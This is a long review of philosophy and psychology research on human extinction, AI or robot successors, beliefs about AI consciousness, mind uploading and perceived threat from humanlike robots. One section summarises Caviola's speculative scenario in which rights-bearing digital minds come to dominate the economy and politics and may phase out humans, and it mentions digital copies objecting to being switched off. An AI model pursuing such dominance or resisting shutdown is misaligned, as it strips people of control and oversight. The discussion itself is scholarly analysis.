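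He then points out that everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and no world leader treats this as a crisis. The prospect of nobody replacing them, however, would be a catastrophe. He argues that, in certain practical respects, it matters more to people that strangers will live after them than that they or the people they love survive.

Part of his explanation is that people want to preserve what they value, and because death stops them from doing it themselves, they use traditions to pass the task on. Belonging to a family, community or nation also lets them picture a future in which they would still feel at home, so that it seems "more like a party one had to leave early".

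### Objections to Scheffler

Scheffler conjectures about how people would react, and limits his claim to those who share the reactions. The philosopher Susan Wolf doubts that the despair would be justified. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*, she accepts that the news would be disorienting at first but thinks people ought to "snap out of it", because they would still have time to create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other. Her objection doesn't refute the psychological prediction, since people may despair without good reason.

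Wolf and Harry Frankfurt also question whether the reaction is as unselfish as it looks. If the end of humanity would take away my own life's purpose, I have a selfish reason to want humanity to continue. But the philosopher Mark Johnston notes in Boston Review that a few more generations might be enough to keep my projects going, in which case this reason would not make me worry about a disaster several centuries away.

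Johnston mainly disputes the claim that unborn strangers matter more than loved ones. He argues that a condition that makes it possible to value things need not matter more than the things themselves. Otherwise, the Big Bang would matter more than anyone's children. Scheffler had anticipated a version of this objection that used oxygen as the example. He answered that people care about humanity's survival in its own right and would see its end as a reason for other things to matter less, whereas a lack of oxygen would only stop them from caring about anything. This answers part of the objection but does not show that unborn strangers matter more than loved ones.

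The comparison is also uneven, because in the infertile world everyone now alive still dies and nobody follows them. If only the combination seems catastrophic, that does not show which of the two is worse. Johnston suggests a fairer test, in which a person's loved ones are in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. The person can save them, but if they are saved, a doomsday device will wipe out humanity after they have died naturally. Even this test needs adjusting, because future people would vastly outnumber the prisoners, and a little goodwill toward each future person could decide the choice.

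Johnston also argues that if present lives need a human future, that future must be of a certain quality. He imagines humans who survive only as docile food for aliens, or who do nothing but take part in reality television. A cancer researcher or a novelist who foresaw either future would take little comfort in humanity's survival.

### Whether machines could take the place of future people

Scheffler wrote about future human beings, but Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, broadens this to "human-like beings" and argues that robots could be the later generations. If the existence of later generations helps to make our lives meaningful, we have reason to make their existence more likely. Artificial offspring might be a safer way to do this than biological children because they would be less vulnerable to disease and infirmity. Danaher regards this as one reason among others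 and allows for having both kinds of offspring. People alive today would benefit even if the robots came much later, as long as humanity had committed to the project and was likely to succeed.

Danaher argues that genes are irrelevant because the infertility scenario distresses people who were never going to be parents or relatives of the missing generations. They must therefore care about something more general, such as the continuation of lives with similar values and projects. But the missing people are all human, so the scenario shows that people care about strangers without showing whether they would be just as satisfied with nonhuman successors.

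Scheffler's examples of activities covered by the afterlife conjecture suggest that machines with human values would keep some of them worthwhile but not others. A mathematician could leave an unfinished proof to an AI that wanted to complete it. A composer would need listeners who could enjoy the music. Cancer research would lose its point, because the artificial offspring Danaher wants would be free of human diseases. Someone devoted to keeping a language or a religion alive would have to ask whether machines that spoke or prayed were really taking part. Machines with alien values would keep very few of these activities worthwhile.

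Another explanation for the dismay is that people love humanity. Sauchelli has also defended a qualified version of this claim, arguing that our reactions to a series of possible futures reveal a direct concern for humanity's survival and flourishing, and so for future generations, and that this concern counts as love. Scheffler reached a similar view in later work. This argument relies on how philosophers expect people to react, and the same reactions might come from fear, habit or a sense of duty.

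If the claim is right, it makes replacement harder to accept, because people who love something do not usually think an equally good substitute makes up for its loss. Parents would not trade their child for a cleverer one. Much then depends on what "humanity" means. Machines cannot continue a biological species, but if people love the species together with the culture and personal meanings it has sustained over its history, machines that kept the culture going would preserve part of what they love. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, traces concern about extinction to our attachment to humanity, whereas he takes Scheffler to rely mainly on our contribution to its future well-being. Conscious machines could benefit from such a contribution, but they could not satisfy an attachment to humans unless people came to see them as human.

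### Whether people think machines could be conscious

A person who thinks that machines cannot have experiences will see an AI civilisation as a world in which nobody experiences anything, however much science or poetry it produces. Danaher replies that we infer other people's consciousness from their behaviour and should treat robots the same way, so if we worry that robots might not be conscious, we should worry equally about future humans. But other humans also have brains like ours, which is evidence of consciousness that we don't have for robots. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, thinks we may never be able to tell whether an AI is conscious. Someone who agrees might have to decide whether to let AI replace us without knowing whether it is conscious.

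Scheffler considered a drug that would make people falsely believe humanity was going to continue. He thought people would not find the drug as good as a real future, because their activities would only seem to matter. By the same reasoning, a mistaken belief that our successors are conscious might comfort people without giving them what they wanted.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. The survey defined subjective experience as a system perceiving the world and having feelings, such as pleasure and pain, from its own point of view.

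| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Median chance that it will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Median chance that it will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Median chance that it will never exist | 10% | 25% |
| Agree that developers should never choose to build it | 17% | 41% |
| Agree that it would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 46% | 59% |

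The two groups' median forecasts are similar, but people within each group disagreed widely. Both groups gave a median probability of 60% that we would be able to tell if an AI had subjective experience.

The groups differed more over what such experience is needed for. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list that most AI researchers thought required it. People could therefore disagree about whether a machine civilisation with courts and novels was a society or only machinery.

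People are more sceptical when asked about specific machines. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reported five experiments in which 3,455 participants imagined future AI systems that looked, behaved and functioned exactly like humans. On average, they rated even the most advanced systems about as conscious as an ant, and far less conscious than a chimpanzee. They gave higher ratings to an exact digital copy of a human brain, an AI with a physical body, an AI that experts called conscious, and an AI with which they had formed an emotional connection. Ratings rose most when the AI had gradually developed out of a human and kept that person's memories and character.

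Given that result, people seem readier to believe that a mind is conscious if it was once human than if engineers built it from nothing, even when the two behave alike. If so, they might mind transformation less than replacement partly because they expect transformed humans to still be conscious. The experiments measured beliefs about consciousness, though, not how good or bad participants thought either future would be. The averages also hide a wide split, with many participants giving the most advanced systems very low ratings and many others giving them very high ones.

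Other surveys appear to contradict each other. Caviola says in PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?* that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible in principle, whereas the experts he surveyed put the chance at 90%. The 23% is hard to reconcile with the public's estimate of a 60% chance of conscious AI by 2100. Some of the gap probably comes from how the questions are asked, since a person who doubts that machines could ever be conscious may still give a middling number when asked for a probability.

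Beliefs about existing systems vary just as much. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that one in five US adults in 2023 believed some AI systems were already sentient. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 US residents and found that most attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT, and that those who used it more attributed more, according to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?*. That majority includes people who answered "a little", which could mean they think ChatGPT is about as conscious as an ant. Using ChatGPT may change people's minds about whether it is conscious, or people who already think it is may enjoy talking to it more. Comsa (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees a growing readiness to attribute sentience to AI, but surveys that ask different questions are weak evidence of a trend.

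### How people could give up control by choice

If people come to see machines as conscious, an AI future will seem less empty to them, but they may also become more likely to bring it about. Caviola describes how humans could lose control by granting rights to digital minds, meaning AI systems or brain simulations that people regard as able to fare well or badly. The scenario requires five steps, all of which must happen, and he calls it highly speculative.

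The scenario begins when people create digital minds that want to run their own lives. Companies might build them because a friend who is content to be property seems inauthentic to customers. Mourners might want a convincing copy of a dead relative, and such a copy would probably object to being switched off, as the relative would have. The desire for freedom could also emerge by accident in AI agents that pursue long-term goals. This step assumes that developers want such minds or cannot avoid making them. The scenario would not begin if developers could build equally useful minds that are happy to serve and customers preferred those.

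The scenario then requires people to believe that these minds deserve moral concern, whether or not the machines feel anything. Present scepticism is an obstacle, but specialists whom Caviola and Brad Saad surveyed expect most citizens to accept the existence of digital minds within ten years of their creation. In *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025) compare beliefs about AI consciousness with attitudes to animal consciousness, and argue that social and economic factors shape such beliefs as well as psychological ones. People may even protect AI that they don't believe is conscious. PRISM describes economic games in which participants refused to "harm" an AI that they explicitly said was not conscious.

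Concern has to lead to rights that carry power, such as owning property, earning wages and voting. People currently resist this step most. Dreksler and colleagues told respondents to assume they were confident that an AI had subjective experience. Both groups were still least willing to give it autonomy, civil and political rights, or computing rights such as access to energy, although 49% of the public supported computing rights. They were much more willing to give it responsibilities. The specialists in the Caviola and Saad survey expected about half of citizens to support basic protection from harm within a decade, and about a third to favour going further. But these rights may not need majority support. A court could decide that existing laws already cover some digital minds, or a government could grant them legal standing for commercial convenience, as it does for companies.

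Digital minds with rights would next have to become dominant. If they worked faster than humans and kept their earnings, they could come to own most of the economy. If they could vote and copy themselves, they could also win elections. Both outcomes depend on rules that people have yet to write. Cheap copying could push their wages down to the cost of their computing power, leaving them poor. A law that counted a thousand copies as one voter would remove much of their political advantage.

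Finally, the digital minds would have to decide that humans are not worth keeping. They might decide this even if they were not hostile and shared our values, Caviola argues, because a machine might be able to live well on far fewer resources than a human needs. Humans might likewise choose to humanely phase out a group whose members each needed a trillion dollars to live well. This step assumes that efficiency outweighs everything else the digital minds care about. They might feel loyal to their makers, respect property rights, or value humans as people value rare species. If keeping humans took a negligible share of their resources, they might do so. Caviola also suggests separate jurisdictions, with humans governing Earth and digital minds governing the rest of the accessible universe.

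In this scenario, people would lose control through many decisions to treat particular beings fairly, without deciding to give it up as they would in a handover. The people most willing to grant the rights would probably also see the new majority as real persons, and they might regard the result as less of a loss than sceptics would.

### An experiment that changes only the successor

No published experiment appears to have changed only what comes after humanity while keeping the deaths the same. The sterility version of the experiment by Schubert and colleagues removed the killing, but humanity had no successor in either case. The experiments on AI consciousness varied the machine but did not ask about human extinction. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* announced a questionnaire for philosophers that includes the possibility of a new species of humans replacing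 us, but philosophers are a poor guide to what the public thinks.

The simplest test would use two randomly assigned groups. Both would read that a natural virus leaves everyone infertile, that nobody dies early and that the last human dies in old age. One group would then read that nothing descended from humans or made by them carries on. The other would read that AI systems continue to do science, make art and maintain the cities. Everyone would rate the outcome on a scale from extremely bad to extremely good, so that people who welcomed it could say so. The AI must have no part in causing the infertility, because otherwise participants might be reacting to an attack.

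Two more groups would help to explain any difference. One would also be told that the AI systems are conscious, and the other would read that the successors are a new biological species that scientists grew from altered human cells. If only the conscious AI improved the ratings, that would suggest people care mainly about minds, whereas descent or kinship would be the better explanation if only the biological species did. Detecting a small difference between two groups (0.2 standard deviations) would take about 400 people in each, or 1,600 across all four groups.

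The researchers would also have to ask participants whether they believed the machines were conscious. Many people rate even a perfect imitation of a human as no more conscious than an ant, and one sentence in a scenario saying that an AI is conscious may not change their minds. If describing the AI as conscious didn't change the ratings, participants might not care whether their successors have minds, or they might not have believed that these ones did.

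Researchers could use Parfit's three outcomes as a second measure, adding AI successors only to the outcome in which everyone dies. So few people found extinction uniquely bad under the original wording that their share would have little room to fall. A fall would be much easier to detect with the utopian version, but researchers would have to delete its statement that all human knowledge and culture would be lost.

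## Why people approve or condemn mind uploading

Psychologists have studied mind uploading more than any other radical change that humans might undergo. But nearly all the evidence comes from one group, led by Michael Laakasuo at the University of Helsinki, and from versions of a single story about a scientist who uploads himself.

### The story and the questions

The story takes place in 2050. Henry Willington, a 42-year-old neuroscientist, thinks he has found a way to transfer a human mind to a computer. Getting permits for human experiments would take a long time, and he is confident that the method is safe, so he tries it on himself. He injects a swarm of cell-sized machines into his blood. In his brain, the machines study one cell until the computer can simulate it perfectly. One machine then replaces the cell, controlled by the simulation. They repeat this for every cell, until all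 of Henry's thinking happens in the computer, and then they disconnect. His body collapses and he "awakens inside the computer".

The roboticist Hans Moravec devised this procedure in the 1980s. The researchers chose it because it leaves only one Henry, so participants do not have to decide which of two copies is the real one.

Participants then answered nine questions on seven-point scales. Three were about how moral, acceptable and appealing the decision was. The rest included whether it made them angry, whether the law should forbid it and whether the scientist deserved punishment. The approval score is the average of the nine answers. It measures how participants morally judged somebody else's act, not whether they would upload themselves. A participant who objected only to the missing permits would also score as condemning uploading.

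### Purity, sexual disgust and science fiction

Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, reported four studies with 952 participants in total. They started with few predictions and measured many traits to see which correlated with approval.

Three traits stood out: concern for purity, sexual disgust and interest in science fiction. On the purity scale, people answer questions such as whether chastity is an important virtue and whether breaking standards of decency makes an act wrong. On the sexual disgust scale, they rate how disgusting they would find things such as hearing two strangers have sex. The table shows how many points approval rose or fell on the seven-point scale with each extra point on a trait. Each analysis also adjusted for the other traits in its row and, in most cases, a few more.

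| Participants | Purity | Sexual disgust | Interest in science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans, online | −0.25 | not reported | +0.10 |
| 160 visitors to a Finnish library | −0.27 | not measured | +0.24 |
| 221 visitors to the same library | −0.27 | −0.20 | +0.29 |
| 303 Finnish students, online | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.21 |

In the two library samples, someone who scored 6 on purity would rate their approval about one point lower than someone who scored 2. The pattern appeared in two countries, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the three traits together explained only 9% of the differences in approval among the students, and even the fullest analysis of the library visitors explained only about a third.

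Many other traits did not predict approval, including education, the six main dimensions of personality, skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and disgust at germs and dirt. People who enjoy analytical thinking approved more, but this link vanished once the researchers took purity into account. Finnish women approved less than Finnish men, but there was no difference among people with the same interest in science fiction.

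The researchers concluded that religiosity mattered in the United States but not in secular Finland, but their figures only partly support this. Before they controlled for answers to the questions about moral values, each extra point of religiosity went with 0.18 points less approval in both countries. Controlling for those answers removed the link in the Finnish sample and only weakened it in the American one, so religious Finns may also condemn uploading because of the moral views that go with their religion.

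None of these results shows that a trait causes approval. Science fiction may make uploading seem less strange, or people who already like the idea may seek out stories about it. The researchers also ran two randomised experiments that varied the story. In one, Henry's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The other varied whether his heart stopped after the transfer and whether the story described how he felt afterwards. None of these changes made a detectable difference. The researchers inferred that people object to the transfer itself, wherever the mind ends up. However, only about 40 people read each version in the first experiment, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

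### Machiavellianism and the greater good

Some researchers on AI risk worry that the first person to upload could gain superhuman abilities, and that the technology might attract people who would abuse them. In *The dark path to eternal life* (2021), Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues looked for signs of this attraction among 1,007 English-speaking adults recruited online. They measured three "dark" traits: psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness), narcissism, and Machiavellianism (a calculating willingness to manipulate others). They also presented twelve dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to push a stranger in front of a runaway trolley to save five workers. People who accept such sacrifices score as utilitarian.

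The table gives the simple correlation of each measure with approval of Henry's upload. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Correlation with approval |
|---|---|
| Sexual disgust | −0.32 |
| Utilitarian answers to the dilemmas | 0.26 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 |
| Disgust at germs and dirt | −0.08 |
| Narcissism | −0.01 |

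Before collecting the data, the researchers publicly registered a prediction that people higher in psychopathy would be more approving of mind uploading. Their original model showed a weak link, but it disappeared when they simplified the model. They then tried Machiavellianism instead, which fitted better and remained a significant predictor when they included all three dark traits. Because they had not registered this prediction, the result is exploratory and needs to be confirmed in a fresh sample. They had registered the prediction about sexual disgust, and the data supported it. Conservatives also approved less, and sexual disgust still predicted condemnation after the researchers took political views into account.

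Laakasuo and colleagues overstated their findings when they wrote that these substantiate the worry about selfish people exploiting uploading. Machiavellianism correlated with approval at 0.18, so it accounts for about 3% of the differences in approval. Henry, the man participants judged, also skipped the permits for a human experiment, and manipulative people may mind rule-breaking less. A version in which he waits for the permits would help to show whether they approve more of uploading itself or are just more tolerant of rule-breaking.

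The link between utilitarianism and approval of mind uploading also has more than one possible explanation. Utilitarians may see death as a waste of future happiness and welcome any way to avoid it. But people with dark personality traits also tend to accept sacrificing one person to save five, perhaps because they care little about the victim, so a high utilitarianism score does not always reflect concern for the greater good.

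### Afterlife beliefs and the sense that one's life matters

The same 1,007 people had also answered questions about death and meaning, which Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues analysed in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023). These analyses were exploratory, and they are not an independent check on the 2021 results because they used the same participants.

People who thought that the conscious personality ends with the body approved of mind uploading most, averaging 4.58 out of 7. Those who were uncertain averaged 4.21, and those who believed that it survives in some form averaged 3.91. This last average is close to the midpoint of 4, so as a group the believers were divided or lukewarm, not firmly opposed.

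The researchers also measured three parts of meaning in life: how much people felt that their lives made sense, had a purpose, and mattered in the larger scheme of things. A typical item for the third, existential mattering, is "Even considering how big the universe is, I can say that my life matters". People who scored higher on any of the three tended to approve less of mind uploading, but only mattering was still linked to lower approval when the researchers analysed all three together. The correlation between mattering and approval was −0.19. This link appeared among believers, non-believers and the uncertain. The researchers reported that it was strongest among the uncertain, but the margins of error overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

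Expecting an afterlife explains why someone would not need an upload, but not why they would condemn it. Laakasuo and colleagues point out that people who don't need glasses don't condemn those who wear them. They suggest that believers may see uploading as a kind of suicide, or as taking a decision that belongs to God. People with a strong sense of mattering might see the body as sacred, or already feel that something of them will outlast their death. The study measured none of these beliefs, so these explanations remain guesses.

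### Disgust as a moral signal

The 2018 article favours the explanation that uploading disgusts some people because it strikes them as a violation of what a person is. Disgust at germs and dirt did not matter, which fits this explanation because it suggests that people were not simply recoiling from the tiny machines in the blood.

It is less obvious why sexual disgust should matter. The researchers suggested that sexual disgust and condemnation of uploading might both be about treating a person as an object. One item on the disgust scale, for example, is about discovering that somebody you dislike has sexual fantasies about you. Laakasuo (2018) offered another explanation in *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading*, a press release from his university. He suggested that digital minds could reproduce by dividing, like amoebas, which would make sex obsolete. Alternatively,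 people with traditional views about the body may both score high on sexual disgust and condemn uploading, without either reaction causing the other.

*Age and moral disgust*, a research plan on ageing and stigma, describes disgust as a possible cause of a moral judgement, a consequence of it, or a feeling that turns a neutral act into a moral matter. The uploading studies do not show which of these is right, because they measured how easily people feel disgust in general and did not make some participants more disgusted than others. The closest they came was to replace the needle with a capsule that Henry swallows, in case the injection itself was repellent. The average rating of his actions as disgusting or "dirty" barely changed, from 2.9 to 2.7 out of 7, though these ratings came from different samples in different countries.

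Even if disgust does cause condemnation, disgust could be a good or a bad guide to what is wrong. Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, defended it as a guide in "The Wisdom of Repugnance", an essay against human cloning. He argued that revulsion can express a moral understanding that people cannot fully put into words. For example, few people could give a conclusive argument against incest between consenting adults, yet most would trust their revulsion more than a clever argument in its favour. Kass has condemned transhumanist technologies on similar grounds.

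Critics reply that people often feel disgust at things that are unfamiliar rather than wrong. According to *Socio-technical context for insertable devices*, eyeglasses were once controversial, and most people now accept pacemakers even though they sit inside the body. If revulsion were a reliable guide, it should not have faded so easily. Kass's defenders can answer that people also get used to things that really are wrong, and that some disgust seems justified. *The Challenge of the Yuck Factor in Public Acceptance*, a review of reactions to engineered living materials, lists racism and corruption among the things that can provoke disgust.

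The uploading studies offer little support for Kass's argument. It is most persuasive when nearly everyone shares the revulsion, as with incest, but the average participant found Henry's actions only mildly disgusting. Condemnation also depended partly on how a person feels about pornography and strangers having sex, which seems irrelevant to whether uploading is wrong. Kass could answer that both reactions come from respect for the human body, and that the people who feel them most strongly see something that others miss. A survey cannot refute that, but he would still need a reason to trust the reactions of those people more than the reactions of people who feel little revulsion.

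People who value purity do not seem to dislike new technology in general. In *The shallow of your smile*, 303 people answered questions about devices that change how emotional a speaker's voice sounds. Science fiction fans were again more accepting, but people who valued purity were, if anything, slightly more accepting too. Purity may matter only when a technology affects the body or the person more deeply, but two technologies are not enough to establish that.

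### Souls and copies

Laakasuo and colleagues linked condemnation of uploading to the intuition that mind and body are separate. In myths from ancient Egypt to Siberia, souls travel, and many cultures have rules about where a soul may go and who may send it there. If people think of uploading as moving a soul, they might apply similar rules to it.

Belief in a soul could also make people more favourable to uploading, since someone who thinks that minds can leave bodies may find it easier to believe that Henry really woke up in the computer. But someone who thinks that God gave Henry his soul may believe that it stayed behind, or that he had no right to move it. The 2018 studies did not ask participants whether they believed in souls, and the 2023 study asked about survival after death but not whether Henry's soul went with him.

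People may also doubt that the upload is the same person, even if they accept that it is conscious. Philosophers disagree about a similar case, in which a teletransporter destroys the traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), 40% of philosophers in one survey said that the traveller dies and 35% that they survive. Cryonicists, people interested in having their bodies preserved for later revival, are also split, although the technology attracts people who hope it will work. About half of those in another survey thought an emulation of them would be them in the ways that matter.

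The Helsinki studies cannot measure this doubt well, because in their story Henry himself wakes up. Thornton, Lang and colleagues asked about it directly in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (2024). Their 128 participants spent an average of 71 minutes on a website that used clips from the television comedy *Upload* and the video game *Soma* to tell the stories of two fictional uploads. Most participants were noticeably concerned that an upload would not truly be them, and only 28% would accept surviving as a copy. Still, 38% said they would upload if their body was dying, and most thought the new existence would be worth living.

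These figures are weak evidence of how common the doubt is in the population, because the sample was small and the website had shown people an upload existing as both an original and a copy, which would make the problem hard to overlook. They do suggest that people can have doubts about identity without refusing to upload. For a dying person, a chance of surviving as an upload may be better than none, and a copy could still comfort the family.

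### Fear of death

In the second library study, people who feared death more also approved of mind uploading more, as would be expected if uploading offers a way to escape death. Each extra point on a death anxiety scale was associated with 0.15 points more approval. This link was already weak, and it fell to 0.11 and lost statistical significance once the analysis included sexual disgust. The summary of the 2018 article nevertheless lists it among the main findings, and the 2023 article treats it as established.

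The 2018 article also reports that people who condemn suicide approved of uploading more, and presents this as evidence that participants did not see Henry's act as suicide. But the article says that higher scores on its suicide scale mean greater acceptance of suicide. If that description is right, people who were more accepting of suicide were also more accepting of uploading. Either way, the link disappeared when the researchers added the questions about moral values, so it doesn't show whether people think Henry killed himself.

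Terror management theory offers a broader account of how the fear of death shapes attitudes. It holds that people know they will die and would feel constant terror without the protection of a cultural worldview that promises them some form of immortality. That immortality can be literal, like heaven, or symbolic, like being part of a nation or leaving lasting work. The theory's best-known prediction, the mortality salience hypothesis, is that reminders of death make people defend their worldview more strongly. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something else unpleasant, such as dental pain. All participants then judge a person who praises or criticises their country.

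The theory can predict different reactions to uploading depending on a person's beliefs. A reminder of death might make an atheist keener on uploading as a technological route to immortality, but make a devout believer more hostile to it because it competes with the afterlife they believe in. The 2023 results loosely fit this pattern, since people without afterlife beliefs approved most. They fit a simpler explanation just as well, which is that people want to be uploaded if they expect no other life after death.

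The results fit another of the theory's predictions less well. Jong, Ross and colleagues explain in *The religious correlates of death anxiety* that, under the theory, people who are uncertain about religion should fear death most, because they have neither a firm faith nor a firm alternative to protect them. If so, and if fear of death drove approval of uploading, people uncertain about the afterlife should have approved most. Instead, their approval fell between that of the other two groups. This test is only indirect, because the groups probably also differed in their moral views.

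Failed replications have cast doubt on terror management theory's claim that thinking about death leads people to defend their worldview. *Many Labs 4* (2019) repeated a classic 1994 experiment with 2,220 participants in 21 laboratories and could not reproduce the result, with or without help from the original researchers. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more failures, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. Reminders of death do make people think about it, as Rife and colleagues (2025) confirmed with 3,447 participants in eleven countries in *Registered Replication Report Study 3 from Trafimow and Hughes 2012*.

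Several hundred published experiments appear to support that step, but researchers may have published their successes but not their failures. In *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) reviewed between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. They estimated that only about a fifth to a quarter of the successful studies would succeed again if repeated exactly. The studies averaged around 28 people per group, and Chen and colleagues recommended 200. They still concluded that some of the effects must be real. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critic's analysis of the same data, rejects that conclusion and puts the typical effect close to zero after correcting for selective publication. Neither analysis lets readers tell which of the ordinary positive results to trust.

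These problems do not directly undermine the uploading results, because the Helsinki researchers did not try to remind participants of death and even shortened the death anxiety questionnaire to avoid doing so. But the problems do remove a reason for confidence in the results, since a weak correlation in one sample would be more believable if it followed from a well-tested theory.

In the study by Thornton and colleagues, some participants who wanted to live forever said they were afraid of dying, while others wanted more time to see the world. More participants chose a fixed extension of life (41%) than immortality, which many expected to be lonely or boring. Participants ranked being there for loved ones after death first among the attractions of uploading, by a wide margin, so attachment to others may draw people to uploading at least as much as fear of death does.

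### From one upload to a whole species

Henry volunteers to upload his mind and does so alone, while billions of ordinary humans remain. If everyone uploaded, biological humanity would end, children would have no say, and people who refused might face pressure to upload. A person could therefore approve of Henry's choice but be horrified if everyone made it.

Some of the objections might also apply to mass uploading. Someone who thinks the human body is sacred would presumably object to a billion uploads at least as much as to one. Laakasuo's suggestion about sex becoming obsolete makes more sense for a population than for a single scientist, who cannot end sexual reproduction by himself. Doubts about identity become far more serious, because if uploads are only replicas, uploading everyone would make humanity extinct and leave a population of copies.

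Fear of death is less likely to carry over to views on whether biological humanity should end, because it only gives people a reason to want uploads of themselves or those they love. Someone might hope to upload and still want others to go on having children in the ordinary way.

People asked about their own upload do not seem to worry much about its effect on humanity. Thornton and colleagues had participants choose their three biggest worries from a list of fourteen. The impact on humanity came tenth, far behind mental abuse and the fear that life would lose its meaning. However, the study's website had told the stories of two individuals, and a story about the last biological human might have changed the ranking. None of these studies tested whether people judge the same procedure differently when everyone goes through it rather than one person.

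## Fear of losing what makes humans distinctive

In the uploading studies, a human became something like a machine. People also react when machines come to look, think or feel like humans. They may fear what such machines could do to them, and may also wonder what would still be special about being human.

### Two kinds of threat

Psychologists who study relations between human groups distinguish realistic threats, which endanger a group's safety, jobs or material resources, from identity threats, which undermine what makes the group distinctive. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski et al., 2016) applied this distinction to robots. The researchers measured realistic threat by asking people whether they agreed that robots are causing more job losses, and identity threat by asking whether advances in robotics are "threatening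 to human uniqueness".

The concept of identity threat comes from social identity theory, which holds that people want their own group to differ from others. When another group becomes too similar, people often stress the differences that remain.

A machine that thinks well can pose both a realistic threat and a threat to identity. It could take people's jobs or outwit them in a conflict, and it matches them at something many regard as a mark of being human. A machine that seems to feel adds less to the realistic threat, except perhaps in jobs such as nursing and therapy. But it may threaten identity more, because feeling is what people most expect machines to lack.

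Either threat can exist without the other. A swarm of mindless drones could kill people without making anyone doubt that humans are special. A perfectly safe AI that provided everyone with a generous income could still make human achievement seem ordinary by writing better novels than any human. People could therefore feel an identity threat after a handover to AI even if they were safe and rich. In practice, people who report one threat tend to report the other, and the correlation between the two was 0.65 in the 2016 study.

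In open-ended interviews reported in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population*, some people feared that machines would displace workers or attack people, while others were uneasy about a nonhuman intelligence that acts independently. Some of this second group thought that acting on one's own free will was what set humans apart.

### Robots that look human

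*Blurring human-machine distinctions* (Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, 2016) tested whether human looks alone make robots seem threatening. Each of 182 Italian adults saw photographs of one robot, which was either plainly mechanical (such as a robotic snake), a humanoid with a head and limbs but visible machinery, or an android built to copy a human body exactly. Participants then rated their agreement with four statements on a seven-point scale: that the robot lessens the value of human existence, could damage relations between people, could easily be used for evil, and will soon control humans. The average rating was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. Participants found the more human-looking robots more threatening, but even those who saw an android disagreed with the statements on average.

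In a second study, 51 psychology students, 49 of them women, rated all three types and said whether each blurred the boundary between humans and machines. *I, Robot* (Müller, Gao and colleagues, 2020) repeated this study with 55 students at a Dutch university and found the same pattern.

| Type of robot | Blurs the boundary: Italian students | Blurs the boundary: Dutch students | Damages humans: Italian students | Damages humans: Dutch students |
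|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 1.73 | 1.89 | 2.78 | 2.02 |
| Humanoid | 2.72 | 2.87 | 3.08 | 2.56 |
| Android | 4.47 | 5.76 | 4.16 | 4.12 |

Statistically, the blurring accounted for part of the effect of robot type on expected damage in the Italian sample and all of it in the Dutch one. However, participants rated blurring and damage at the same sitting, so someone who disliked androids for another reason could have given them high scores on both. The damage scale also mixes threats to identity with realistic threats, such as evil uses and control over humans, so only some of the greater harm that people expect from humanlike robots concerns identity.

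Ferrari and colleagues compare androids to impostors. In an earlier study, gay participants judged that a straight person who claimed to be gay blurred the boundaries of their group. An android that passed for human might similarly seem to blur the boundaries of humanity, even without any intent to deceive. A visible mark, such as a tattoo, would make androids easier to identify, but it might not remove the discomfort if people mainly dislike the mixture of human and mechanical features.

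Photographs may exaggerate negative reactions to androids. Ferrari and colleagues cite a study in which 24 people met an android in person, and 45 of their 70 comments expressed some positive feeling.

### Machines that outperform or disobey people

Yogeeswaran and colleagues asked whether a robot's abilities matter as well as its looks. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with a robot. Some saw an android whose hair, skin and clothes copied those of its human engineer. Others saw a humanoid that was clearly a machine. In half of the videos, the robot and the narrator claimed that new robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the other half, they claimed only that the robots could do these things. Participants then answered questions about robots in general.

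| What participants saw | Realistic threat (1–7) | Identity threat (1–7) | Support for robotics research (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android that outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android, no comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Humanoid that outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Humanoid, no comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Superior ability raised both threats when the robot was an android, but not when it was a humanoid. Participants in a pilot study thought the two robots were about equally capable, so disbelief in the humanoid's abilities probably doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that people see a capable humanoid as a useful machine under human control, whereas neither looks nor ability sets humans apart from a superior android. But the study used only one robot of each type, and people may have disliked something else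 about this particular android.

Without the claim of superiority, the android was no more threatening than the humanoid. This seems to contradict the photograph studies, but the questions differed. Ferrari and colleagues asked about the robot in the picture, and one unsettling android might not change a person's opinion of robots in general.

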